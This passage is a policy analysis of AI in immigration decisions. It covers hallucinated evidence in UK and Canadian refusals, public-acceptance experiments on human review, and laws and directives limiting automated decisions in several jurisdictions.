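Policy search carries a different risk, because an official may cite a source that doesn't exist. Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum* quotes a Guardian report about a Moroccan woman who had fled a forced child marriage and a violent husband. The Home Office refused her claim based on a country policy note that nobody could find, and a judge who rejected her appeal had also relied on it.

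The quoted account doesn't establish how the error arose or link it to Asylum Policy Search. Language models are known for inventing references, but people also misremember titles. In either case, anyone who tried to open the note would have discovered the problem. The Home Office says officials who use its search tool need to open the full document, which is a sound safeguard against this kind of error if they follow it. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges may now use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise evidence, so an appeal may not provide a completely separate check.

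### The refusal of Kémy Adé

In late February 2026, Canada refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. According to the refusal letter, her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. The letter listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting.

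*When AI gets it wrong*, a newspaper column by a Canadian immigration lawyer (Powell, 2026), says the applicant had never done any of this work or claimed to have done it. The Toronto Star broke the story in March. A note in the letter disclosed that generative AI had supported the processing of the application, which the Star believed was a first for a Canadian immigration refusal. The note added that an officer had verified all the generated content and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. This wording comes from the Star passage quoted in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot.

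Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said he could not understand how a human could have made the decision. The department replied that a human officer had made it and that generative AI had played no part in the decision-making, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026). (The headline calls her Nigerian, but the article says she is from France.) Vukelic asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. Neither Peoples Gazette nor Powell, writing in April, reports a new decision.

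#### What might have gone wrong

Vukelic thinks the software hallucinated the job description. That is the simplest explanation, but according to Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, the refusal referred to a completely different occupation code from the one on Adé's application. These codes come from a national classification that lists typical duties for each job. If someone entered the wrong code, a model might have described the duties of that occupation quite accurately. The text could also have come from another applicant's file.

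The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A better model might prevent an invented job description, but it wouldn't correct a wrong code or prevent two files from being mixed up. The department's published replies don't establish which of these happened.

The official's check failed in all three cases, perhaps understandably. The refusal was logically consistent, because the duties of someone who wires control panels do not match the experience of a medical researcher. An official who checked only whether the reason made sense would have accepted it. Finding the mistake required comparing the duties in the refusal with those in the application, so "verified" should mean at least that an official has made this comparison.

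It is also unclear whether the software affected the decision or only the letter. The official may have refused Adé because of an incorrect summary, in which case the AI helped decide the case, whatever the department's rules say. Or the official may have refused her for another reason and then sent a letter containing the wrong duties. The department's denial would then be literally true, but Adé would not have learned the real reason for the refusal.

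#### What the department means by "deciding"

The department has described its rules on generative AI in several ways.

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The department uses no "external" generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to support decisions |
| February 2026, briefing for the minister | The department doesn't allow generative AI tools to support decisions, but uses generative AI "for creating summaries" |
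| February 2026, Adé's letter | Generative AI supported the processing, and an officer verified the content |
| Later in 2026, reply to a journalist | Officials may not use generative AI when deciding an application |

The 2024 statement, recorded on openparliament.ca, did not rule out tools built inside the department. IRCC launched such a tool in early 2026, a chatbot called IRCC Assistant (Beta) that staff can use for writing, summarising and analysis. The published accounts of Adé's case don't identify the tool that produced the text.

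The later statements are compatible only if preparing a summary for an official doesn't count as part of the decision. The minister's press secretary made this distinction when she said that AI tools help with "generating summaries for officers" but play no role in decisions, according to Narcity's *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*. The distinction holds if the official checks the summary against the file, but not if the official relies on it for the facts, which largely determine whether someone qualifies. The department's assurance to Jagannathan that officials may not use generative AI when deciding therefore doesn't rule out generated text reaching them.

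The department published its first AI strategy in the same month as Adé's refusal. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* acknowledges that AI "lacks nuanced understanding and ethical judgment". Narcity reports that the strategy nevertheless lets AI make assessments and recommend options, but not refusals. An incorrect summary can have much the same effect as a recommended refusal, because an official who reads that an applicant for a research post has spent two years wiring control panels may refuse the application without any recommendation.

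Adé's case alone can't show how common such errors are. Immigration lawyers told The Canadian Press that the quality of decisions has fallen, and some link the decline to a rise in court challenges. The Federal Court received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020 and more than 28,000 in 2025. But the increase began in 2021, before generative AI tools were in wide use, and the department attributes it to several factors. The count also doesn't separate cases that involved generated text from the rest.

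The department knows which letters carried the disclosure, so it could produce better evidence by taking a random sample of them and comparing every stated fact with the application. It should also keep the generated text, the material given to the model and the official's edits in each applicant's file. Vukelic could then see what the officer saw, and the department could tell whether the mistake came from the model, the occupation code or another person's documents.

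## Experiments on what the public accepts

Canada's immigration department defended its refusal of Kémy Adé partly by pointing to the human officer's role. Several experiments have tested how much that role matters to the public. People mostly prefer a process that includes a human, but participants in a British experiment on work visas cared much more about accuracy, cost and the right to appeal.

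### Choosing between visa systems

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features are combined at random. Each respondent saw five pairs of systems that the Home Office might use to decide on work visas, and picked one from each pair. They then did the same for residents' parking permits. For about half the respondents, the council issued permits according to location and had little discretion, while for the rest it considered need and caring responsibilities and had a lot.

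In one visa pair, the first system cost £10 per application and used an algorithm that was right 99% of the time, with details available on request. The second cost £100 and was right 80% of the time, and its workings were secret. Both allowed appeals and left the whole decision to the algorithm. A single choice between them cannot show which feature mattered, because several differ at once. Across thousands of choices, differences in the other features average out, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would pick a system. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

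| Feature | Compared with | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right 99% of the time | 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal | Appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Cost of £100 | £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost of £1,000 | £10 | −20 | not tested | not tested |
| Private developer | Home Office | −5 | not tested | not tested |
| No information about the algorithm | Available on request | −3 | −5 | −3 |
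| Personal data not shared | Shared | not tested | +7 | +8 |
| Official makes 25% of the decision | None | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Official makes 50% of the decision | None | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Official makes 75% of the decision | None | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Giving an official 75% of a visa decision, the largest share on offer, made people only 4 points more likely to choose the system. The right to appeal was worth more than twice as much. People apparently cared more about being able to challenge a wrong decision than about an official's part in making it. If the extra human work raised the cost of an application from £10 to £100, the loss of 8 points would outweigh the gain. (It is unclear whose money respondents had in mind. The paper's list of features describes a cost to the applicant, but its sample screen describes a cost to the government.)

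Respondents valued human involvement about as much for visas as for parking permits over which the council had little discretion. Where the council had a lot of discretion, they liked giving an official a quarter of the decision but valued a larger share hardly any more. Horvath and colleagues interpret this as a wish to cap human involvement. That is odd if discretion is the best reason for involving a human, though respondents may have feared that council staff would play favourites. The evidence is thin, however, because the 4-point gain from giving an official a quarter of the decision is significant only at the 10% level, and the gap between visas and high-discretion permits could be chance.

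The researchers also expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of inaccurate or expensive systems, but found little sign of this. Of the 66 combinations they tested, five were statistically significant at the 10% level, slightly fewer than expected by chance. In the visa task, the algorithm's accuracy mattered about as much to participants when an official made three-quarters of the decision as when the algorithm made all of it. Participants may have thought the accuracy rate described the whole system, or may not have considered how the features affected one another.

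It is also unclear what "75% of the decision" means. An official might review every file, decide three files in four, or settle some questions and leave the rest to the software. Since every system on offer used an algorithm, the experiment can't show how many people would have preferred an official working alone.

### Explaining a refusal

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, distinguished two kinds of transparency, access to an algorithm and an explanation of its decision. The Dutch experiments used two scenarios, a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation had a stronger effect on trust than access did, and some of the effect extended to the human decision-maker, but the results were not robust across the two scenarios. Grimmelikhuijsen treats the visa refusal as a case with little discretion, a description that fits an income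 rule better than a judgement about a marriage.

FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, by Fang and colleagues (2025), with a mixed outcome. Explanation again increased trust, but this time access mattered too. Governments therefore have no good reason to treat explanation and access as substitutes.

More trust may harm applicants if a convincing explanation of a wrongful refusal makes them less likely to appeal. Explanations can similarly make officials more willing to accept wrong advice. Tests of explanations for applicants should therefore include some wrong decisions and measure how many people notice that they are wrong.

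### How much the official does

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, described the human role more concretely. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of four procedures. Participants read how their procedure would work in three settings: deciding where police should search people for weapons, admitting pupils to a school, and placing refugees in towns where they were likely to find work. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

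| Who decides | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, without an algorithm | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Official, who always does a separate analysis | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Official, who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm, which nobody can override | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

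People gave the highest ratings to the procedure in which an official and an algorithm both analysed every case, and the lowest to the algorithm alone. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation, and even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint of the scale. The sample was not typical of the country, since 63% were men and more than three-quarters had a degree.

In the third row's procedure, an official usually relies on the algorithm alone, which is close to a nominal sign-off. Yet people rated it almost as fair as a decision by an official without an algorithm, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.168). This should worry anyone who wants officials to actually review decisions, because a department that cared only about appearances could save a lot of work with little damage to its reputation.

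How much a human reassures people also depends on who that human is. For police searches, an officer working alone scored no better than the algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest this may reflect distrust of the police after the murder of George Floyd. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few of the city's officers were Black. Visa applicants who expect officials to be prejudiced might likewise prefer software.

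Which process people consider fairer may also depend on the task. In a study by Nagtegaal, also cited by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, public employees thought human decisions were fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithmic decisions were fairer for simple ones. For a partner visa, that would favour having software check the couple's income and an official assess their relationship. The refugee scenario can't test this because it concerned where refugees should live, not whether they could stay.

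### Deciding or supervising

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in a study of software that detects illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rent out property, then ran an online experiment with 223 people. In one version, a civil servant examined the software's output on a flagged property and decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the other, the warning was based on the software's output alone. Involving the civil servant raised perceived fairness by 1.25 points on a seven-point scale.

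The civil servant's involvement also accounted for about 32% of the variation in how able people thought the decision-maker was, and 18% in how well-meaning they thought it was. Even so, the average rating for good intentions stayed below the midpoint. People may dislike receiving a warning from the council, no matter who decides to send it.

The order of the questions may partly explain the large effect. Participants answered 17 questions about the decision-maker before rating fairness, which would have drawn their attention to the most obvious difference between the two versions. The British respondents, by contrast, had to weigh human involvement against five other features.

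Yurrita and colleagues offer a different reason, which is that their civil servant made the decision instead of supervising the software. Earlier experiments in which a human only supervised found no significant difference in perceived fairness. In one of them, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023), a human checked only the cases in which the software was least confident. This explanation is plausible and fits the gap between the second and third rows of the table above. But the studies also differed in their methods, so only an experiment that randomly assigned participants to one arrangement or the other could settle the question.

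If the suggestion is right, referring only uncertain cases to officials may do little to make the public see the process as fair.

The holiday rental study also tested whether people prefer readable rules. In the interviews, 20 of the 21 property owners judged the system's integrity partly by how it reached its decision, and many wanted to know which rule they had broken. In the experiment, however, participants rated software that applied rules no higher for integrity than software that calculated a probability. The experiment could have missed a small effect, because its 223 participants were spread over eight versions of the scenario.

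### Who gets the blame

Legal scholars have worried that officials will follow software's advice so that they can blame it if something goes wrong. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public would accept that excuse. American respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Some read that an algorithm had recommended probation, some that it had recommended prison, and some that the judge had received no advice.

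Across two samples totalling 2,765 people, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice received 9 points more blame on a 100-point scale than a judge who had no advice, and a judge who rejected the advice received about 6 points more. Neither difference was significant in a second experiment with 1,423 people. The algorithm therefore gave the judge no detectable protection from blame. Tentative evidence suggests that some respondents thought a judge who followed the algorithm had failed to use their own judgement.

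This suggests a political incentive to keep a human in the process, since a minister who can't blame software has good reason to want to say that an official considered the case. But this is an inference, because a judge made the decision in every version and no participant read about an algorithm deciding alone. The incentive is also only to have a visible human, so a nominal sign-off might be enough. It may be weak too, since Ozer and colleagues found no effect on people's willingness to vote for the judge.

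Officials' beliefs about blame may matter more than the public's views. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. She suggests that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if the decision turns out badly. If so, they are relying on an assumption about the public that may be wrong.

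The drunk-driving scenario resembles a wrongful grant. The researchers did not test the opposite mistake, so the study does not show how much blame an official would face for a wrongful refusal.

### Perceived fairness and decision quality

These experiments measured perceived fairness, which is people's opinion of how fairly an authority makes decisions. They involved no real decisions, so they can't show that involving a human improves decision quality, which depends on how many wrongful refusals and wrongful grants the authority makes and whether officials use their discretion properly.

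Human review can increase public support for a system while making it less accurate. In an earlier example, officials' overrides lowered accuracy from 95% to 92.75%. In the British visa results, each percentage point of accuracy between 90% and 99% added roughly 1.1 points of support. The drop in accuracy would therefore reduce support by about 2.5 points, while human involvement could increase it by as much as 4. On these very rough figures, people would prefer the reviewed system even though it made 22 or 23 more mistakes per 1,000 cases.

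They might do so knowingly, or because they wrongly assume that an official makes the system more accurate. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found some evidence of both. Their respondents thought that an official and an algorithm analysing every case together would be more accurate than either alone, and this belief explained much of their preference for the combination over an official alone. The belief may well be mistaken. In the review of 106 experiments described earlier, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. But beliefs about accuracy did not explain respondents' dislike of leaving decisions entirely to an algorithm, so better information might not remove it.

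### Is acceptance valuable in itself?

One reply is that public acceptance matters even when it does not make decisions more accurate. Horvath and colleagues, like Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, draw on work by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which links fair procedures to compliance with the law and to the belief that an authority is legitimate. A government could reasonably tolerate a few more mistakes in return for a system that people regard as legitimate.

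It is hard to say whose acceptance should count. Voters have a claim to be heard because the government acts in their name, but most will never apply for a visa to their own country, and a wrongful refusal affects them little. The argument about compliance mainly concerns applicants, whom these experiments did not survey as a group. Applicants may have different priorities. Those in Canada, for example, worry a great deal about delay, but the British experiment did not include waiting time.

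Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people whether they would want a procedure used if the decision affected them personally. The answers seemed no different from those about its use for the public in general, which is mildly reassuring. But participants in these experiments only imagined being refused, and none of them had to pay the fee or live with the result. The researchers cite evidence that such experiments predict real behaviour well, but that doesn't establish how refused applicants would react. Their survey and the British one also predate ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed since.

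Even if acceptance is valuable in itself, it does not justify a nominal sign-off. The American respondents gave their highest ratings to a procedure in which the official always did a separate analysis, so a department can't claim that support if its officials merely approve the output. Real review of every case is expensive, and the British results suggest that a reliable right of appeal could win more support, probably for less money, since officials would re-examine only contested decisions.

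## Laws and directives that limit automation

An appeal can correct a refusal only after it has happened, but laws can also limit in advance what software may do. Some of these laws depend on whether a question needs judgement, and others on how much harm a decision could do, whether it is a refusal, or whether the person affected objects. These rules give quite different results for the couple applying for a partner visa.

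### Questions that need judgement

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue fully automated decisions if a legal provision permits it and there is (in translation) "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment". An authority has discretion if it can choose what to do once an applicant meets the legal conditions, and a margin of assessment if it has latitude in judging whether the applicant meets them. German courts normally review an authority's reading of a vague term in full, and recognise a margin of assessment only in limited areas, such as examination grades.

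Deciding whether a relationship is genuine may therefore involve neither discretion nor a margin of assessment in the German legal sense, even though it takes a lot of judgement. If so, the only legal barrier to automating that decision would be the lack of a provision permitting it, which a legislature could add.

Section 24 of the same Act requires an authority that uses automatic means to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automated procedure would miss. A free-text box on the form can't satisfy this duty if nobody reads it, so the authority needs a way to refer such cases to an official.

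Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, fit the partner visa better. An authority may automate a decision only if nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. An official could therefore find the relationship genuine and leave the software to check the income and issue the permit. People must write the processing rules based on the law, so an authority can't use rules that machine learning has inferred from past cases. Anyone who doesn't get what they asked for must be able to have a person review the decision for free.

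The Finnish authority judges in advance which matters need individual consideration, so a department with a long queue has an incentive to decide that fewer do. Rules written by people can also be unlawful, as Robodebt's income averaging was. Finland partly addresses these problems by requiring a formal decision before an automated procedure starts, with documented rules and named people responsible for them.

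Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act is more permissive. Since 2018, section 28 has allowed a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or "automatically". It makes no exception for decisions that involve discretion, so the Act doesn't stop an authority from automating a judgement about a marriage. Other laws still apply, including the EU's data protection rules.

### Canada's four levels of impact

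The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits automation according to potential harm. Systems at Levels I and II may make decisions "without direct human involvement", but at Levels III and IV the "final decision must be made by a human". This wording comes from the version introduced in April 2023. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. Its summary of the amendments in *Progress on AI in government* lists changes to transparency, senior accountability and testing, but none to the human decision requirement.

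A department finds its system's level by completing a questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points and the 41 safeguard questions up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points can deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

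| Level | Score | Impact | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Software or a human |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Software or a human |
| III | 51–75% | High | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | A human |

A system that scores 95 points, or 56%, is at Level III, so a human must make the decision. If the department earns the deduction for safeguards, the score falls to about 81 points, or 48%, and the decision may be fully automated. A refusal has the same consequences for the applicant in both cases.

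The weights are also odd. Questions about data can add up to 55 points, questions about the system's impact up to 52, and the question about the type of decision at most 8. A department that doesn't know an answer has to select the option with the lowest score, so missing information can make a system look safer and could even remove the requirement for a human decision.

The directive's levels don't distinguish grants from refusals. IRCC's visitor visa system is at Level II, so the directive would allow the software to refuse applicants. The department has chosen to let only officials refuse them. It could change this without an amendment to the directive, although it would have to update its assessment.

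The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to triage by machine-defined criteria and to any score, recommendation or summary that an official receives while deciding, as well as to final decisions. A machine-generated summary of a permanent residence application would therefore count as partial automation, even if the department says that AI plays no part in its decisions.

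The directive does not cover systems that apply straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age or, probably, a simple income threshold. Departments therefore do not have to assess every tool that does a simple calculation, but a department that wrongly believes its arithmetic follows the law may never assess it. Robodebt's designers, for example, could easily have described income averaging as a calculation.

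### Automatic grants and the European travel authorisation

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is designed to screen people who can visit most of Europe without a visa. Its software compares each application with security and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. The 2018 regulation calls a match a "hit". If there is no hit, the central system "shall automatically issue a travel authorisation". If there is one, staff first check whether the matching data concern the applicant. If they do, or if doubt remains, officials in a member state assess the application and decide. The regulation forbids those officials from deciding automatically on the basis of a hit from the risk indicators.

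The EU has planned the launch for the last quarter of 2026, so there is no operating record yet of how carefully officials examine hits.

This rule is easier to enforce than one based on discretion or impact, because an auditor can look for refusals that lack an official's assessment. But it doesn't set how many cases officials see. A government under pressure could narrow the risk indicators so that they flag fewer applications, or widen them until officials have only a minute for each flagged application.

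The ETIAS approach suits travel authorisations better than partner visas. ETIAS checks for reasons to refuse a traveller, while a couple applying for a partner visa has to prove that they qualify. The absence of a security hit does not show whether their relationship is genuine.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law. An immigration department would normally need the last exception, which allows it to automate refusals if the authorising law contains suitable measures to protect the applicant's rights.

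The word "solely" leaves unclear whether the rule covers decisions that a person only nominally signs off. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar question in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, which concerned a German company that calculated credit scores for lenders. The company argued that the lender made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The legal scholar De Cooman describes the test as whether the lender relies (almost) exclusively on the score.

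A score for visa applicants could also count as a decision if officials nearly always followed it. The ruling concerned a private company that passed scores to other firms, so applying it within a single government department would require further legal argument. It would also be difficult to prove that officials relied on the score, because a high rate of agreement doesn't show why they agreed.

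Regulators' guidance focuses on the official's work. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's July 2025 guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

#### What an applicant can find out

People subject to such decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Affaire C‑203/22* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a request to the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and how to reconcile it with trade secrets. The applicant, CK, had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

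The court ruled in February 2025 that the company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending a complicated formula would not. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

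If software misreads a payslip and automatically refuses a couple's application, the right to information could let them find out which income figure it used. But this right applies only to automated decisions under Article 22, so the couple may not have it if an official was meaningfully involved, even if the software supplied the wrong figure.

#### The British version

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22's general restriction on solely automated decisions with broader permission and safeguards. The new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". People affected by significant automated decisions must receive information about them and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

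Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, including data about health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A partner application can reveal a couple's sexual orientation, so the Home Office might have to meet these conditions before fully automating such decisions. However, courts may define sensitive data more narrowly in these cases.

The Act requires organisations to consider how far a decision was reached through profiling when they assess whether human involvement was meaningful. It doesn't specify how long an official must spend or what they must read. The ICO's guidance under the earlier law already treated "rubber-stamped" decisions as lacking meaningful involvement. Under the new Act, ministers can make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. Such regulations could make the test clearer, but this power also lets a government that uses automated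 systems influence the standard for its own officials.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties for the companies and authorities that build and use AI. It classes many systems that help to examine asylum, visa and residence applications as high-risk. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. Article 26 requires the authority using the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

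None of these provisions forbids an automatic refusal, and the Act's definition of AI generally excludes business rules written solely by people. The Act's duties therefore might not apply to a rule that wrongly omits a disability exemption, even though they would apply to a more accurate machine learning model.

Article 14 also requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as software that finds a face in camera footage, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can remove this requirement for migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. Someone whom border cameras wrongly match to a watchlist could then lose the second check. The exception does not affect most visa applicants, because they knowingly provide their photograph and fingerprints, which is not remote identification.

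Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision that harms them. It applies when an authority bases its decision on a high-risk system's output, even if an official makes the final decision. It could therefore help a couple whom Article 22 doesn't cover because a person reviewed their file. The digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025) examines the two rights together because someone affected by AI may need more than one legal remedy.

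The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament approved amendments (*Simplification de la mise en œuvre des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026) that postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as border control (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*). Article 86 is in a separate chapter but depends on the high-risk classification, so it is unclear how far applicants can rely on it before then. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring many systems already in use into line.

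### Can officials do what these laws expect?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on this subject. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them rely on oversight that people mostly can't provide.

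A ban on solely automated decisions can fail if officials review the decisions only nominally. Giving officials real discretion may not help either, because people often follow bad advice from software and reject good advice. According to Green, "meaningful" oversight usually means that officials can disagree with the software, understand it and consider other information. He cites evidence that people are bad at judging when to override software, that explanations can increase misplaced trust in it, and that training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

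Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems seem acceptable. A government can praise software for being more accurate than its staff, then answer criticism by pointing out that staff can overrule it. If something goes wrong, managers can blame the employee who followed the software's advice. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work. Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied the system deserved more of the blame for its use.

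He finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin Supreme Court case about risk scores in sentencing. The court allowed judges to consider a score but upheld Loomis's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to give judges a score that must never change a sentence.

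Green would require an agency to justify a system before using it, and would prohibit some uses however accurate the system was. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Trustworthy software could mostly or entirely handle decisions that need little discretion, while untrustworthy software should play no part in decisions that need a lot. In the cases in between, people would decide by default, and the agency could add software only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

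That research would start with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, then test the officials who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case, and monitoring would continue after launch. None of the policies Green surveyed required a test of people and software together before deployment.

#### Replies to Green

Green's claim about what people can do is too broad. The Allegheny workers were less likely to follow wrong scores, probably because they could check other records. Many of the experiments that worry Green gave participants no such independent information. He mentions the Allegheny study but gives more weight to evidence of harmful overrides.

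A department could also object that his proposal holds software to a higher standard than officials working alone. Officials make mistakes too, and nobody has to prove their accuracy before they start. Keeping a slow and inconsistent process while researchers test a replacement can also harm people waiting for decisions. This is a fair objection to an indefinite ban, but a weaker one to a trial of a few months.

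Regulators don't necessarily think that human oversight is enough. The EDPS calls it "one important control" alongside other governance measures. Its 2025 report also identified flawed assumptions about oversight and proposed practical safeguards (Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Green accepts that better design might help, such as asking people to decide before they see the software's advice. But he doubts that it can fully solve the problem, because reviewers have to check software that an agency bought because it predicts better than they do.

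Democratic approval is probably the weakest part of his proposal when applied to immigration. Applicants usually can't vote in the country that decides their case, and voters might approve a system that treats applicants badly. Public consultation would at least let lawyers and migrants' organisations object, but courts would still have to protect applicants from a system that was popular but unlawful.

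Requiring prior evidence is still justified despite these objections, provided that the trial matches the system officials will use. The Home Office tested asylum summaries before launching them nationally, but specialists had screened every summary in the pilot. Green's approach would have required the department either to test unscreened summaries too or to keep the screening after launch.

### The ordinary duty to give reasons

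Some protections apply whether or not a decision is automated. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2021) compares the duty to give reasons in Denmark, Germany, France, the UK and EU law. The details differ, and neither France nor the UK has a single duty that covers every decision. But authorities in all of these systems must often explain the facts and law behind a decision well enough for the person affected to challenge it.

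Olsen and colleagues distinguish this legal explanation from a causal one. For example, if a Danish authority refuses to compensate a parent for earnings lost while caring for a sick child, it has to explain why the illness isn't "serious, chronic or long-term" under the statute, but not what happened in the caseworker's brain. They argue that the authority shouldn't have to describe an algorithm's calculations either, as long as its legal reasons meet the usual standard.

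An official who finds that a partner visa applicant's relationship is not genuine would therefore have to connect that finding to the evidence. A reason such as "The model gave a score of 0.31" would not be enough. In a 2019 version of the paper, Olsen and colleagues add that involving a human doesn't by itself satisfy this duty. An official who signs a letter without adequate reasons breaks the rule, just as a program would by issuing it.

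The approach works well when the reasons are visibly inadequate, as in the Canadian cases about standard refusal notes. It is less useful when the reasons look sensible but didn't produce the decision. An official's real motives can be hidden too, but software can have the same hidden influence on thousands of files. Danish law requires explanations to be truthful, which should help if the authority keeps enough records to show what the official relied on. To check that an explanation is truthful, a court would therefore sometimes need to know what caused the decision, which Olsen and colleagues consider unnecessary for the explanation itself.

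One proposal for keeping automated drafting up to the human standard is an "administrative Turing test". An official and a program separately draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which draft is the program's, chooses the more convincing one and finalises it. The program then learns from the final decision.

A convincing draft can be wrong. For example, a program could describe job duties fluently and persuade the senior official, even though the applicant never had that job. The senior official should first check both drafts against the file, and sometimes reject both. Writing two drafts also cancels most of the time saved, so a department would probably use the test on a sample.

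Their other model randomly assigns some cases to human drafters and the rest to the program. This costs less, and the random assignment would let a department fairly compare the two groups' later appeals and errors, a benefit they don't emphasise. The human drafts would also give the program new examples when medical knowledge or social conditions change, so that it didn't learn only from its own work.

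### Applying the rules to the partner visa

The table shows how each rule would apply if it governed the British partner visa. In the second column, the couple have documented their income and relationship well. In the third, software finds an income of £28,200 and no exemption.

| Rule | Could software grant the visa? | Could software refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Yes, if another provision permits it and no discretion or margin of assessment exists | On the same conditions, but the authority must consider relevant facts the software misses |
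| Finland | Yes, after an official has assessed the relationship | Only if no exemption or human rights question needs individual consideration, with free human review |
| Sweden, section 28 | Yes | Yes, subject to other laws |
| Canada's directive | Yes at Levels I and II | Yes at Levels I and II |
| ETIAS approach | Yes, if there is no hit | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if a law authorises it with safeguards | On the same conditions |
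| UK Act of 2025 | Generally yes, with safeguards and stricter rules for sensitive data | On the same conditions |
| EU AI Act | It doesn't forbid this | It doesn't forbid this |
| Duty to give reasons | It doesn't forbid this | Only with adequate legal reasons |

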